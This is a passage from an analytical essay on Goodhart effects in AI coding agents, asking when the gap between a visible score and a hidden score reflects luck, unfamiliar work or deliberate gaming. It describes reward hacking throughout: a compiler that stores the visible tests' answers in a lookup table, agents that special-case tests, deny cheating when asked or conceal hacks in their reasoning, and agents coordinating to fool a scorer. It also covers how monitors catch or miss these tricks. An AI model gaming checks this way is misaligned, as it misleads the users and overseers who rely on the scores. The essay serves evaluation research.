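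The opposing view is that intent is hard to observe and makes no difference to the gap. If a program fails on real data, the user is just as badly off whether or not the agent meant well. Wang and Huang take the economist's "as if" position, under which a model of an agent's goals only has to predict what the agent does. Ghosh does not assume adversarial intent either, and describes most of the observed cheating as opportunistic. The software interface Ghosh used did not return the models' reasoning, so nobody could have examined it for intent.

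In Kouremetis's experiment, explicit prohibitions reduced the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. This is some indirect evidence that much of the cheating came from agents that did not treat an unstated rule as binding, although the strictest prompt also threatened automatic failure, which could have deterred them. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under that prompt, which ignorance of the rule cannot explain. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. A plain request not to special-case tests cut that to 1, while notices that somebody would review or record the session cut it to between 6 and 8. The numbers are small, but they suggest that unclear expectations contributed more to Sonnet's cheating than confidence that it would not be caught.

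OpenAI's explanation of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour supports the same conclusion. The model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks, and OpenAI attributed this partly to "overeagerness to complete the task", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Denying the cheating when asked is much stronger evidence of an intention to deceive than writing a special case into the code.

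What an agent knew about the check is more useful for explaining a gap between the score and the intended work than whether it meant to cheat. If an agent used information about the check to raise the score without doing the intended work, the effect is adversarial even if the agent didn't recognise this as cheating. A blind search that keeps the fastest version uses only the scores, so the gap is better described as regressional or extremal. Language-model agents that revise code in response to error messages fall between these cases, because they may or may not use what the messages reveal about the check.

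### Is the category too broad?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which also disputes the regressional category, objects that the adversarial category covers too many different things and that its definition refers to agents, while the regressional and extremal definitions are statistical. Mixing the two kinds of definition makes it difficult to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case.

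The post's author withdraws part of this. Goodhart's law seems to resist any single formalism, so mixed definitions may be the best available, and the adversarial category is worth keeping if subdivided. One suggested division separates incentives whose best possible outcome is wrong from incentives that are wrong only locally. A pass mark of 70 is an example of the second kind, because one more point is extremely valuable to an agent at 69 and worthless to one at 71, even if perfect work would get the top score. Another proposed subcategory covers agents that find it easier to corrupt the information reaching the person in charge than to do the work.

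Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already acknowledged in their paper that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He added that later work had led him to the firmer view that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failure modes, caused by misaligned goals or failures of coordination. He thus accepts the overlap and explains it. If he is right, an investigator who has established that an agent gamed a test suite still has to find out whether luck, unfamiliar work or a changed measurement produced the gap. The category's breadth does little harm as long as nobody treats "adversarial" as a complete diagnosis.

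### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from a *Goodhart regime* to a *Campbell regime*. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation is fixed and the agent shifts effort towards the qualities it covers. In the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess, so the evaluation effectively covers fewer qualities. Wang and Huang use Campbell's name more narrowly than Manheim and Garrabrant, whose Campbell case leaves the grader's abilities intact.

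The conjecture assumes that effective coverage never rises as the agent becomes more capable, because more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work. Wang and Huang add that the agent may also degrade the evaluation deliberately. A weak agent needs all its effort for the task. As capability grows, further effort on the task brings diminishing returns, and above some threshold B* the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. Just above the threshold, in a range they call a *capability trap*, a more capable agent could leave the user worse off. They call these claims conjectures because they have not proved that the net benefit of manipulation behaves as the argument requires.

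The earlier two-quality example shows a more basic difficulty. Suppose the grader checks both qualities and the alignment gap is 0.9. Both effective weights are then 1, and the best value the agent can reach on its own objective is √2, or about 1.414. If the agent makes the second quality impossible to check, that weight drops to 0.1 and the best value to √1.01, or about 1.005. So in Wang and Huang's original model, an agent that degrades the evaluation only makes itself worse off.

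Degradation helps the agent only if the grader gives credit for what it cannot assess. If the grader gives an automatic credit of c for the second quality, the agent's objective gains 0.9c, which outweighs the loss when c is above about 0.45. Honest work earned 0.707 on that quality, so a grader that gives unreadable work the benefit of the doubt could easily exceed that threshold. But the incentive to degrade weakens as the agent's effort budget B grows, contrary to the conjecture. The net gain is 0.9c − 0.409√B, before subtracting the effort that the degradation takes. For c = 0.7, it is positive only while B is below about 2.4, so an agent that can do the work well has less reason to obscure it. Wang and Huang get the opposite result because they assume that the benefit of manipulation grows with capability.

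The evidence for the starting assumption is mixed. Language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' short LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, which fits the idea that intricate work is harder to assess. But graders also improve, and in Ghosh's study a language-model judge caught all 55 cheats. The cheating rates also don't show a threshold, since GPT-6 Astra had no violating passes and its less capable predecessor had many. This does not refute the conjecture, because the conjecture assumes that the alignment gap stays constant as capability grows, and developers may have narrowed that gap from one version to the next.

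In July 2026, by Faisal's account, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity benchmark, searching for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. These agents targeted the scorer directly, whereas the Campbell regime concerns work that gradually becomes too hard to judge. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

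## A hard case: software that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones

Diagnosis is easy when agents exchange thousands of messages about deceiving a scorer, but much harder when an investigator has only a program that passes one set of tests and fails another. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied about 2,000 runs with one visible and one hidden test suite. They call every shortfall on the hidden tests reward hacking, but the programs failed for several different reasons.

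### Single features in view, combinations hidden

In each of the benchmark's 30 tasks, an agent must build a working system, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests it can run as it works. The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, separate tests cover selecting rows, joining two tables and grouping results. The hidden tests combine these features, for example in a query that joins two tables, groups the result and then filters the groups. A task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests on average.

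Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, so the visible rate is M and the hidden rate stands in for G. They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements, because the specification says that people will use the features together. A reference implementation passes both suites on every task, which proves that the tests can be passed but not that each one follows from the specification. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found hidden tests that enforced requirements missing from the prompt.

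The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Zhao and colleagues compared three outer programs that repeatedly called the agent and selected which version of the code to develop further. *Linear* refines a single line of versions and returns the last one. *Autoresearch* also refines a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score. *AIDE* builds a tree of versions, repeatedly picking a promising one and having the agent debug or improve it.

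### Similar visible scores, very different hidden scores

Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden scores under all three search programs. Codex got its best hidden scores with AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so no search program was best for every agent.

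Larger systems had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference code. That trend amounts to a rise of about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

However, code size is a poor predictor for any single run. The R² of the trend is only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Larger tasks also differ in programming language: seven of the nine shortest use Python, while all the longest use C or Go. Agents also had less time per feature on larger systems, because each step was limited to ten minutes, or twenty for compilers.

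Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some. Longer search did not reliably reduce the gaps. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew.

An earlier study by the same group, included in the paper as an appendix, found a clearer effect of longer search. Agents sped up small programs for graphics processors, and the hidden test measured whether training a whole AI model also became faster. The share of tasks with a faster small program exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap may come from genuine speedups that barely affect training. If a small program takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed makes training only 1% faster, which timing noise can hide.

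### The compiler that stored its answers

A compiler has to translate any valid program into machine instructions. In one AIDE run, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it instead compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, ran them and recorded their outputs. It stored each output in a 2,900-line table under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program's source text.

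The resulting "compiler" computes the hash of each program it receives, looks up the stored output and emits code that prints it. It has no parser and translates nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

Luck can't explain this result. AIDE kept the top scorer, as the client did with the market reports, but the lookup table would score 97% on every run of those tests. With only 46 visible tests, the choice of tests gives a half-working compiler's pass rate a standard error of about 7 points. Chance could therefore account for much of the genuine compiler's 10-point gap, but not the lookup table's 97-point gap.

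There is a good case for calling the effect extremal. Among programs that translate C, those that pass more feature tests tend to be better compilers. A table of stored outputs is a different kind of program, and its visible score doesn't indicate how it handles new input. The extremal label describes this change of regime but doesn't explain why the agent ended up producing such a program.

The adversarial label explains why the table has the entries it does. Each entry comes from a particular visible test, so different tests would have produced a different table. The agent used what it knew about the check to raise the score without doing the work. Even if it was only doing what the set-up rewarded, that would be a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, which is still adversarial. Inability is also a poor explanation, because the same run had already produced a compiler that passed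 43% of the hidden tests. The failure is best described as an adversarial effect that takes an extremal form.

### The agent's part and the search's part

Zhao and colleagues stress that search can steer an agent away from genuine work. Here, the bad result required both the agent's exploit and AIDE's choice. If the agent had not written the lookup table, AIDE would have had to choose among the other versions, such as the genuine compiler with its gap of 10 points. If AIDE had chosen by hidden score, it would have returned the genuine compiler even though the agent had also written the table.

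AIDE and the agent contributed differently, though. Only the agent used the content of the test programs. AIDE supplied the selection pressure by comparing scores. It does not read the code for signs of cheating, so it would have kept a genuine compiler just as readily if one had scored 98%. A person choosing by visible score would have made the same mistake. AIDE also helped create the incentive to cheat, because it kept prompting the agent for versions with better scores.

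Search also makes rare exploits matter more. If an agent writes an exploit in 2% of its attempts, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one. A search that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will then deliver the exploit whenever it outscores the legitimate solutions.

### The database made of separate handlers

On the SQL database task, agents often wrote separate pieces of code for selecting rows, joining tables, grouping results and filtering the groups. Each piece worked by itself, but the program had no shared record of which columns exist after a join, what other names they have and which totals it has already computed. When a hidden test joined employees to departments and grouped them by a column from the joined table, the grouping code could not find the column. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

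Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate reward hacking, and the code supports them, since the handlers do real work and contain no stored answers. The finished program alone can't establish that the agent was targeting the tests. The agent built only what the visible tests checked, even though the specification asked for more, which is a reason to call the failure adversarial. But a programmer who had never seen the tests might make the same design mistake.

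Luck is again a poor explanation. This task has 15 visible tests, and a database that could handle 35% of queries would pass 15 random ones about once in seven million tries. The 35% is imprecise, though, because it corresponds to about four of only 11 hidden tests. If those tests are a random sample of combined queries, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 69%.

An extremal effect is more plausible. Experienced developers know that users combine features, so they usually build the shared record before the handlers. If such a developer's database passes the single-feature tests, it will probably handle combinations too. Passing those tests is poor evidence that a program with the same handlers but no shared record will do so. This would be model insufficiency, because the visible score leaves out how well the features interact. Confirming this would require showing that visible scores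 predict hidden ones across a range of human-written databases, and SpecBench has only one reference implementation for each task.

### Incapacity and overfitting

Perhaps the agent couldn't build a coherent database. Combined tests are harder than single-feature tests, so a program with random faults will do worse on them. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, and each hidden test needs four features. The program passes 95% of the single-feature tests but only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the combined ones. That is a gap of about 14 points without any gaming or selection.

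Independent faults are a weaker explanation for the SQL database's results. If features failed independently, a 35% pass rate on four-feature tests would mean that each feature worked 77% of the time, and such a program would pass all 15 visible tests only about 2% of the time. A missing shared record fits better, because it causes failures only when features are used together. An agent could still make this design mistake through lack of skill, and the smaller gaps of stronger models also suggest that cause. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an AI-written compiler and operating system, describes a similar problem, in which starting the whole system exposed defects that no test of the compiler tools had covered.

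Ordinary overfitting could also explain the hidden-test failures, since repeated revision can fit code to the quirks of a fixed set of tests without any intention to cheat. An overfitted database should also fail new tests of single features. SpecBench can't be used to check this, because its hidden tests differ from the visible ones both in being new to the agent and in combining features.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) separates the two differences by hiding a random 30% of each problem's original test cases, up to ten. It tested Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on 145 hard but clearly specified programming problems each. Only nine of the 435 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that each failed just one hidden test, three relied on rules of thumb that don't solve the general problem, and two were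 reward hacks.

Such a low rate suggests that most of SpecBench's gap comes from combining features rather than from overfitting to particular tests, although these problems are far smaller than a database and the models date from 2025. The results also suggest that failing a hidden test should not by itself count as evidence of gaming, since only two of the nine failures were clear cases. Passing every hidden test does not rule out gaming either, since three of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions did so.

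### What agents build without visible tests

SpecBench always gives the agent visible tests, so it cannot show whether the tests caused the separate handlers. A Microsoft study, *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), included runs without visible tests. Two agents were asked to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a set of components that other programs can call. In six runs the agents had no access to the 222 tests. In twelve they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The tests had to run on a small demonstration page, because a library's behaviour is visible only when a program uses it.

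In all six runs where the agent didn't have the tests, it produced a real library, which passed between 148 and 189 of them. When the agent had the tests, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161. But in seven of the twelve runs, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. One run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

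To check that the unused code really was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. After this change, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed in a run that had bypassed its library, but 12 failed in a run that used its library properly.

Access to the tests thus improved the behaviour they measured but often made the code less reusable, which they did not measure. Ma and colleagues decline to call this reward hacking, because the tests were valid and the agents could not see the tests' code. Some of it is still adversarial by the definition used here. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", clearly using its knowledge of the check to leave out part of the work. The SQL database may have come about in a similar way, but only runs without visible tests could confirm this.

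### Adding combined tests to the visible suite

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite, leaving the hidden suite unchanged. The average gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that could combine the features if it had feedback, but can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to build.

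If that is right, the agents could make the features work together on the SQL task once a test required it, so inability was not the main problem. But the gap between visible and hidden scores can also shrink because the visible score falls. Suppose a database passes every single-feature test and 65% of the combined ones, a gap of 35 points. If combined tests then make up three quarters of the visible suite, the same database gets a visible score of 74% and a gap of 9 points. Agents usually bring the visible score close to 100%, so a real improvement is more likely, but confirming it requires the hidden scores. With 11 hidden tests, a change of 26 points amounts to about three tests per run.

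This arithmetic can't explain the compiler result, because harder visible tests should lower the visible score and narrow the gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests placed conflicting requirements on tightly connected code, so that fixing one feature broke another. Memorization could also contribute. A lookup table can store the output of a complicated program as easily as that of a simple one, whereas each added test makes a genuine compiler harder to write. Richer visible tests may therefore make memorization more attractive compared with writing a genuine compiler. Counting the lookup tables under each version of the suite would help decide between the two explanations.

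### A compiler that never saw the benchmark

An appendix to the paper applies SpecBench to Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had written for another project. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. AIDE's compilers had a median gap of 55 points. No agent had optimized Claude's compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming those tests cannot have produced the 14.5-point gap.

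Almost all the failures were on tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. These make up 61 of the 299 hidden tests for this task, and Claude's compiler accepted many of the invalid programs. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combine features in valid programs, so the gap between its visible and hidden scores almost disappears on valid code.

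None of the 46 visible tests covers invalid programs. The C language requires compilers to report many errors in such programs, so it is fair to test for this, but doing so goes beyond combining features the agent has already seen in the visible tests. A compiler that handled every valid program perfectly and rejected nothing could have a gap of about 20 points on this task. Part of the compiler gap therefore comes from the lack of invalid programs in the visible tests.

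Zhao and colleagues trace the omission to the compiler's development, which they say relied entirely on GCC's "torture" suite of over 900 valid programs. Someone whose compiler passes that suite will usually have made it report errors in the code too, since programmers need the messages. On this account the effect is extremal, and nothing suggests that the agents knowingly exploited the omission.

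They also present the case as evidence that even careful development under continuous human supervision produces reward hacking. The compiler's history does not fit that description well. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents worked without active human intervention, though he designed their tests and working environment. The agents also used several test suites and compiled real software, including the Linux kernel. Carlini reports that new features frequently broke existing ones towards the end, which gives some support to the idea that demands conflicted in the experiment with added tests.

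Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was harsher. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) sees signs that the compiler was optimized towards its tests and doubts that it will generalize well beyond them. His main example is that it appeared to hard-code the parts of system header files that its tests needed, instead of reading the files. The compiler's high pass rate on valid programs it had never been tuned for is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. However, short test programs may use little of those files, so larger programs could still expose the weakness.

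### Is every positive gap reward hacking?

The four programs have very different histories, but all of them count as reward hacking under SpecBench's definition.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points | Most plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 | Adversarial, in extremal form |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | Unfinished work, possibly with some chance variation |
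| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Extremal effect or incapacity |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Missing kind of test, probably extremal |

The broad definition has some merit because anyone can apply it to thousands of runs without judging what an agent intended, and a positive gap, whatever its cause, misleads a user who trusts the visible score. But Zhao and colleagues describe a positive gap as the agent "gaming the proxy", and their own inspection of the programs does not support that as a general claim. They found deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common, especially among weaker models.

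Another measurement supports the view that the gap is mostly not cheating. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, compared models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro under a standard and a stricter test set-up. According to Cursor, the stricter set-up lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and the newer Opus 4.8 Max's by 14.1. Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points in SpecBench. The tasks are different, but a model that seldom exploits a benchmark can evidently still build systems whose features don't work together. Newer Claude models also exploited the benchmark more in Cursor's tests, while stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench.

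SpecBench's definition is also looser than the one in the theory it cites. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if a change can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The two compilers from the AIDE run meet this condition, because the visible score rose while the hidden score fell to zero. But suppose three successive versions of a program score 60%, 80% and 100% on the visible tests, and 40%, 60% and 80% on the hidden ones. The gap stays constant and both scores rise together, so the proxy is unhackable on these versions, yet SpecBench would count all three as hacked.

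*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a different threshold. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that was correlated with the true reward and ending up with less true reward than some baseline behaviour would achieve. By this definition, a disappointing SQL database would not count as reward hacking if it still passed more hidden tests than a database written without visible tests.

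The verdict then depends on what we count as the true reward. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the runs without tests are a natural baseline. None of the eleven runs that used the tests fell below that baseline on working behaviour, but seven fell below it on whether other programmers could reuse the library.

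## Tests that tell the three effects apart

The gap between visible and hidden scores in SpecBench could not by itself distinguish a table of stored answers from a genuine but unfinished compiler. More measurements can help, because luck, unfamiliar work and gaming should produce different results when someone scores the work again, checks it another way or changes what the agent can see. The procedure below is reasoned from the definitions of the three effects. It is not an established protocol, although researchers have used most of its steps separately.

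1. Estimate the criterion's reliability on ordinary work, and calculate how large a gap noise alone would produce in the selected work.
2. Have experts mark the selected work without seeing its scores. The amount by which their marks fall below the noise prediction is the *excess gap*.
3. Score the selected work on a held-out check of the same requirements.
4. Repeat the job with the criterion hidden from the agent, and read the agent's working record, meaning the log of its commands, edits and any reasoning it wrote down.

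In the market-report example, the best of 20 drafts scored 86, and the shrinkage rule predicts that its quality is about 73. Suppose the client repeats this selection for many reports and the winners always score about 86.

| Experts' average mark | Average held-out score | Effect of hiding the criterion | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 73 | About 73 | Little change | Regressional |
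| 55 | About 73 | Excess gap remains | Extremal: this type of criterion fails for this type of work |
| 55 | About 55 | Excess gap remains if the agent still gets scores | Overfitting to this check |
| 55 | About 55 | Excess gap disappears, and the record shows the agent using the check | Adversarial |

### Predicting the gap from ordinary work

Ordinary work here means deliverables that nobody chose for their scores. Experts mark a random sample without seeing the scores, and the investigator fits a straight line that predicts the expert's mark from the score. Under the noise model, the slope of this line equals the reliability. The experts' errors are unrelated to the score, so they scatter the points around the line without changing its slope. Grading the sample twice with the same judge would take less work, but it would not reveal any error the judge makes both times.

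The line also shows whether the criterion is lenient overall. METR's test suites overrated agents' patches even without selection, and the investigator should subtract a constant error like that before looking for effects of selection. But if the agent tailors every draft to the criterion, the tailoring already affects the scores of its unselected drafts, and subtracting their average gap would hide that effect. Work by people, or by an agent that never saw the criterion, is a safer baseline.

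Luck can produce a large gap between an agent's score and its accuracy on new data when the score is based on only a few rows. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a classification task in which every label was a coin flip, so no method could beat 50% accuracy on new data. The smallest version scored agents on 20 visible rows and the largest on 20,000. An agent that tried 20 sets of random predictions and kept the best would average about 71% on 20 rows, but only 50.7% on 20,000. Luck could therefore explain a 21-point gap in the small version, but the same gap in the large version would be far more than luck would produce.

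The language models that judged these runs did not have to make this distinction, because their instructions were to count a gap on held-out data as reward hacking even if ordinary optimization had produced it. On the coin-flip task, the median gap in the runs they flagged was 25 points.

### How many deliverables the experts must mark

Suppose an expert gives one winning draft a mark of 55, which is 18 points below the predicted 73. The score of 86 leaves half of the variance in quality unexplained, or 50. If the expert's error also has a standard deviation of 10, it adds another 100:

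standard deviation of the mark = √(50 + 100) ≈ 12.2

shortfall = 18 / 12.2 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations

Chance alone would produce a mark this low about 7% of the time, so one such mark is weak evidence. Now suppose the client runs 16 separate jobs, each with 20 new drafts, and the winners' marks again average 18 points below the prediction:

standard error of the average = 12.2 / √16 ≈ 3.06

shortfall = 18 / 3.06 ≈ 5.9 standard errors

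The noise model cannot plausibly explain that, but the 16 deliverables must come from independent selections. If 16 experts marked the same draft, averaging their marks would reduce only their own errors, and the shortfall would be 18 / √(50 + 100/16), or 2.4 standard deviations.

The same variance determines how many deliverables a client needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true excess gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level,

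n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 150 / d² ≈ 1,176 / d²

Detecting an excess gap of 18 points takes 4 deliverables, a gap of 10 points takes 12, and a gap of 5 points takes about 47. Having experts mark more deliverables is better than having them mark each one twice. With two marks each, detecting a 10-point gap would take 8 deliverables but 16 markings, compared with 12 markings if each deliverable is marked once.

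These figures treat the prediction of 73 as exact. If the line was fitted to 40 ordinary drafts, its prediction at a score of 86 has a standard error of about 4 points. All 16 comparisons share that error, so it does not average out, and the shortfall drops from 5.9 standard errors to 3.5. With 400 ordinary drafts, the shortfall would be 5.4 standard errors.

An excess gap can still be due to luck if the judge's errors have heavy tails, because a line fitted mostly to middling drafts predicts poorly at the top scores. An investigator with several hundred marked drafts can avoid assuming normal errors by repeatedly drawing 20 at random, taking the top scorer each time, and averaging the experts' marks for those winners.

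### Scoring the work on an equivalent check

The held-out check should be the same kind as the visible one, such as a second rubric that another person wrote from the same brief. The two checks should give the same average score on ordinary work. Otherwise, a lower held-out score may only mean that the second check is harder. SpecBench's hidden tests of combined features have this problem.

Nobody chose the drafts by their held-out scores, so luck with the visible rubric does not carry over. If nothing but noise is involved, the winners should average about 73 on the held-out rubric. If the held-out rubric gives 73 while experts give 55, rubrics of this kind overrate this kind of work. If both give 55, the held-out rubric is sound, and the work fitted the visible one too closely. A held-out average of 65 would indicate some of each:

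86 − 55 = (86 − 73) + (73 − 65) + (65 − 55) = 13 + 8 + 10

Noise accounts for 13 points of the gap, fitting to the particular rubric for 8, and the failure of this type of rubric for 10. With 16 deliverables and the same 10-point error in the held-out scores, the estimates of 8 and 10 have standard errors of about 3.1 and 3.5. The client would need more deliverables to tell which is larger.

A gap that persists on the held-out check doesn't rule out gaming. An agent that has learned that language-model judges reward confident prose may score well on rubrics it has never seen. Then the criterion has failed for this type of work, and the agent has exploited the failure. Comparing the two rubrics cannot reveal the exploitation, but a judge working without a rubric may notice it, as Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel did with padded medical answers.

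### Hiding the criterion from the agent

When the excess gap disappears on the held-out check, the cause may be overfitting through revision or selection, or the agent may have exploited the original check. To tell these apart, the client can run the job under three conditions, picking the winner the same way in each. In the first, the agent can read the criterion. In the second, it receives only scores, and in the third, it receives neither.

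Overfitting through revision should still occur when the agent receives only scores. Overfitting through selection, including luck with heavy-tailed errors, should occur even when the agent receives no feedback. An exploit that depends on the content of the check, such as a table of stored answers, should disappear once the agent can't read the check. The separation is imperfect because scores also carry information, and some of Ma and colleagues' agents left out work that the tests didn't cover without seeing the tests' code.

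Zhong and colleagues tested part of this with their impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered the agents' success on the original tasks, presumably because the tests help show what the software should do. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their legitimate performance recovered, but they could still write special cases to pass the tests. Because hiding a criterion can lower both score and quality, a client should compare the gap between the two under each condition, not just the scores.

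### Evidence in the working record

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists signs that an agent exploited the check. For example, the agent's code may branch on sample inputs or expected strings, or its reasoning may discuss hidden tests and how the grader handles a submission. The study calls the branching "visible-test overfitting", but that label fits both unintended overfitting and deliberate special cases, so the code alone may not show which occurred.

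A more direct method is to undo a suspected trick and score the work again. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In three scripted runs with six orders, the score was 100% although only half of the orders had correct entries:

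- An honest run attempted all six orders and made mistakes in three.
- A cheating run did three orders and marked all six complete.
- Another cheating run did three orders and removed the others from the list.

Clearing the unsupported marks or restoring the missing orders lowered the cheating runs' scores to 50%. The honest run stayed at 100%, because its score didn't depend on either trick. For a program, the equivalent is to remove a special case and rerun the tests. Kezendirane notes that this kind of label describes behaviour and cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

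Rescoring also distinguishes attempted exploits from successful ones. The rubric in *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, gives the example of an agent that weakens a test which the grader later overwrites. The agent tried to cheat, but its edit can't explain any gap between scores.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* sets a stricter standard for calling a pass a violation. The record must contain evidence that there was a concrete mechanism, that the agent knowingly chose to use it, and that it was relevant to the grade. In one case that did not qualify, an agent wrote the seven tests it was asked for and they passed, but it put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. The verifier should have rejected the work, but nothing suggested that the agent had exploited the verifier.

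People do not always agree on such cases. Two researchers independently labelled 39 passes and agreed on 34 when they only had to decide whether the agent had earned the pass. Their reported kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 32 agreements. When they also had to separate reward hacking from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31, against about 22 expected by chance. The same researcher was harsher in every disagreement, which suggests that the two applied different standards to the same evidence.

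### Held-out tests, model judges and other detectors

Gabor and colleagues compared three kinds of detector with human review: held-out tests, language-model judges and an alarm for edited test files. On clearly specified programming problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and held-out tests added little. The file alarm also flagged runs in which Gemini CLI deleted the test script after solving the problem correctly. But the results rest on only 12 confirmed cases, and people mainly reviewed runs that a detector had already flagged, so an exploit that evaded every detector could have gone unnoticed.

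Judges have done worse on more varied material. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding sessions. On a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it compared several. A judge may therefore do better with honest runs for comparison, and the runs with a hidden criterion could supply them.

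To diagnose gaming, a judge has to tell it apart from honest failures with a similar gap, which is harder than telling it apart from success. Kezendirane tested this on 60 runs by a small Llama agent, scoring each monitor by the chance that it rates a random exploit attempt as more suspicious than a random honest failure with a positive gap. Guessing would score 0.5. A monitor built on the same small model scored 0.64, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.80 (interval 0.66 to 0.93). Gemini caught 9 of the 14 exploit attempts and flagged one of 35 honest failures.

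A simple program with two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts, also with one false alarm, but it was written to find exactly those two tricks. In later scripted runs, the agent raised its completion rate by adding orders that nobody had requested, a trick that no rule or prompt mentioned. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 30 runs. In the repeat experiment, the small monitor flagged all 25 runs and no honest lookalikes, but its explanations described actions that had not happened. A correct verdict from a judge therefore does not by itself establish which mechanism was at work.

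The transcript may also lack the necessary evidence. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on a task of matching telecom records that refer to the same entity. One agent worked from the supplied data, and the other downloaded the hidden answers. Both got full marks, and a check based on the same answers is no longer held out once an agent has found them. Their system, which logs events in the evaluation's own infrastructure, was 96% accurate at determining whether runs had used an available exploit, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts.

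Agents often reveal a shortcut in their notes. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, six of seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had flagged. But they did not always see it as a problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its flagged runs and explicitly questioned its validity in 1%.

A record that looks innocent is weaker evidence. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports cases where the submitted code contained a hack but the agent's reasoning left it out or presented it as legitimate. One of Zhong and colleagues' monitors accepted an agent's claim that it had preserved "backward compatibility", although the change contradicted the task and matched the faulty test.

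### When the procedure gives the wrong answer

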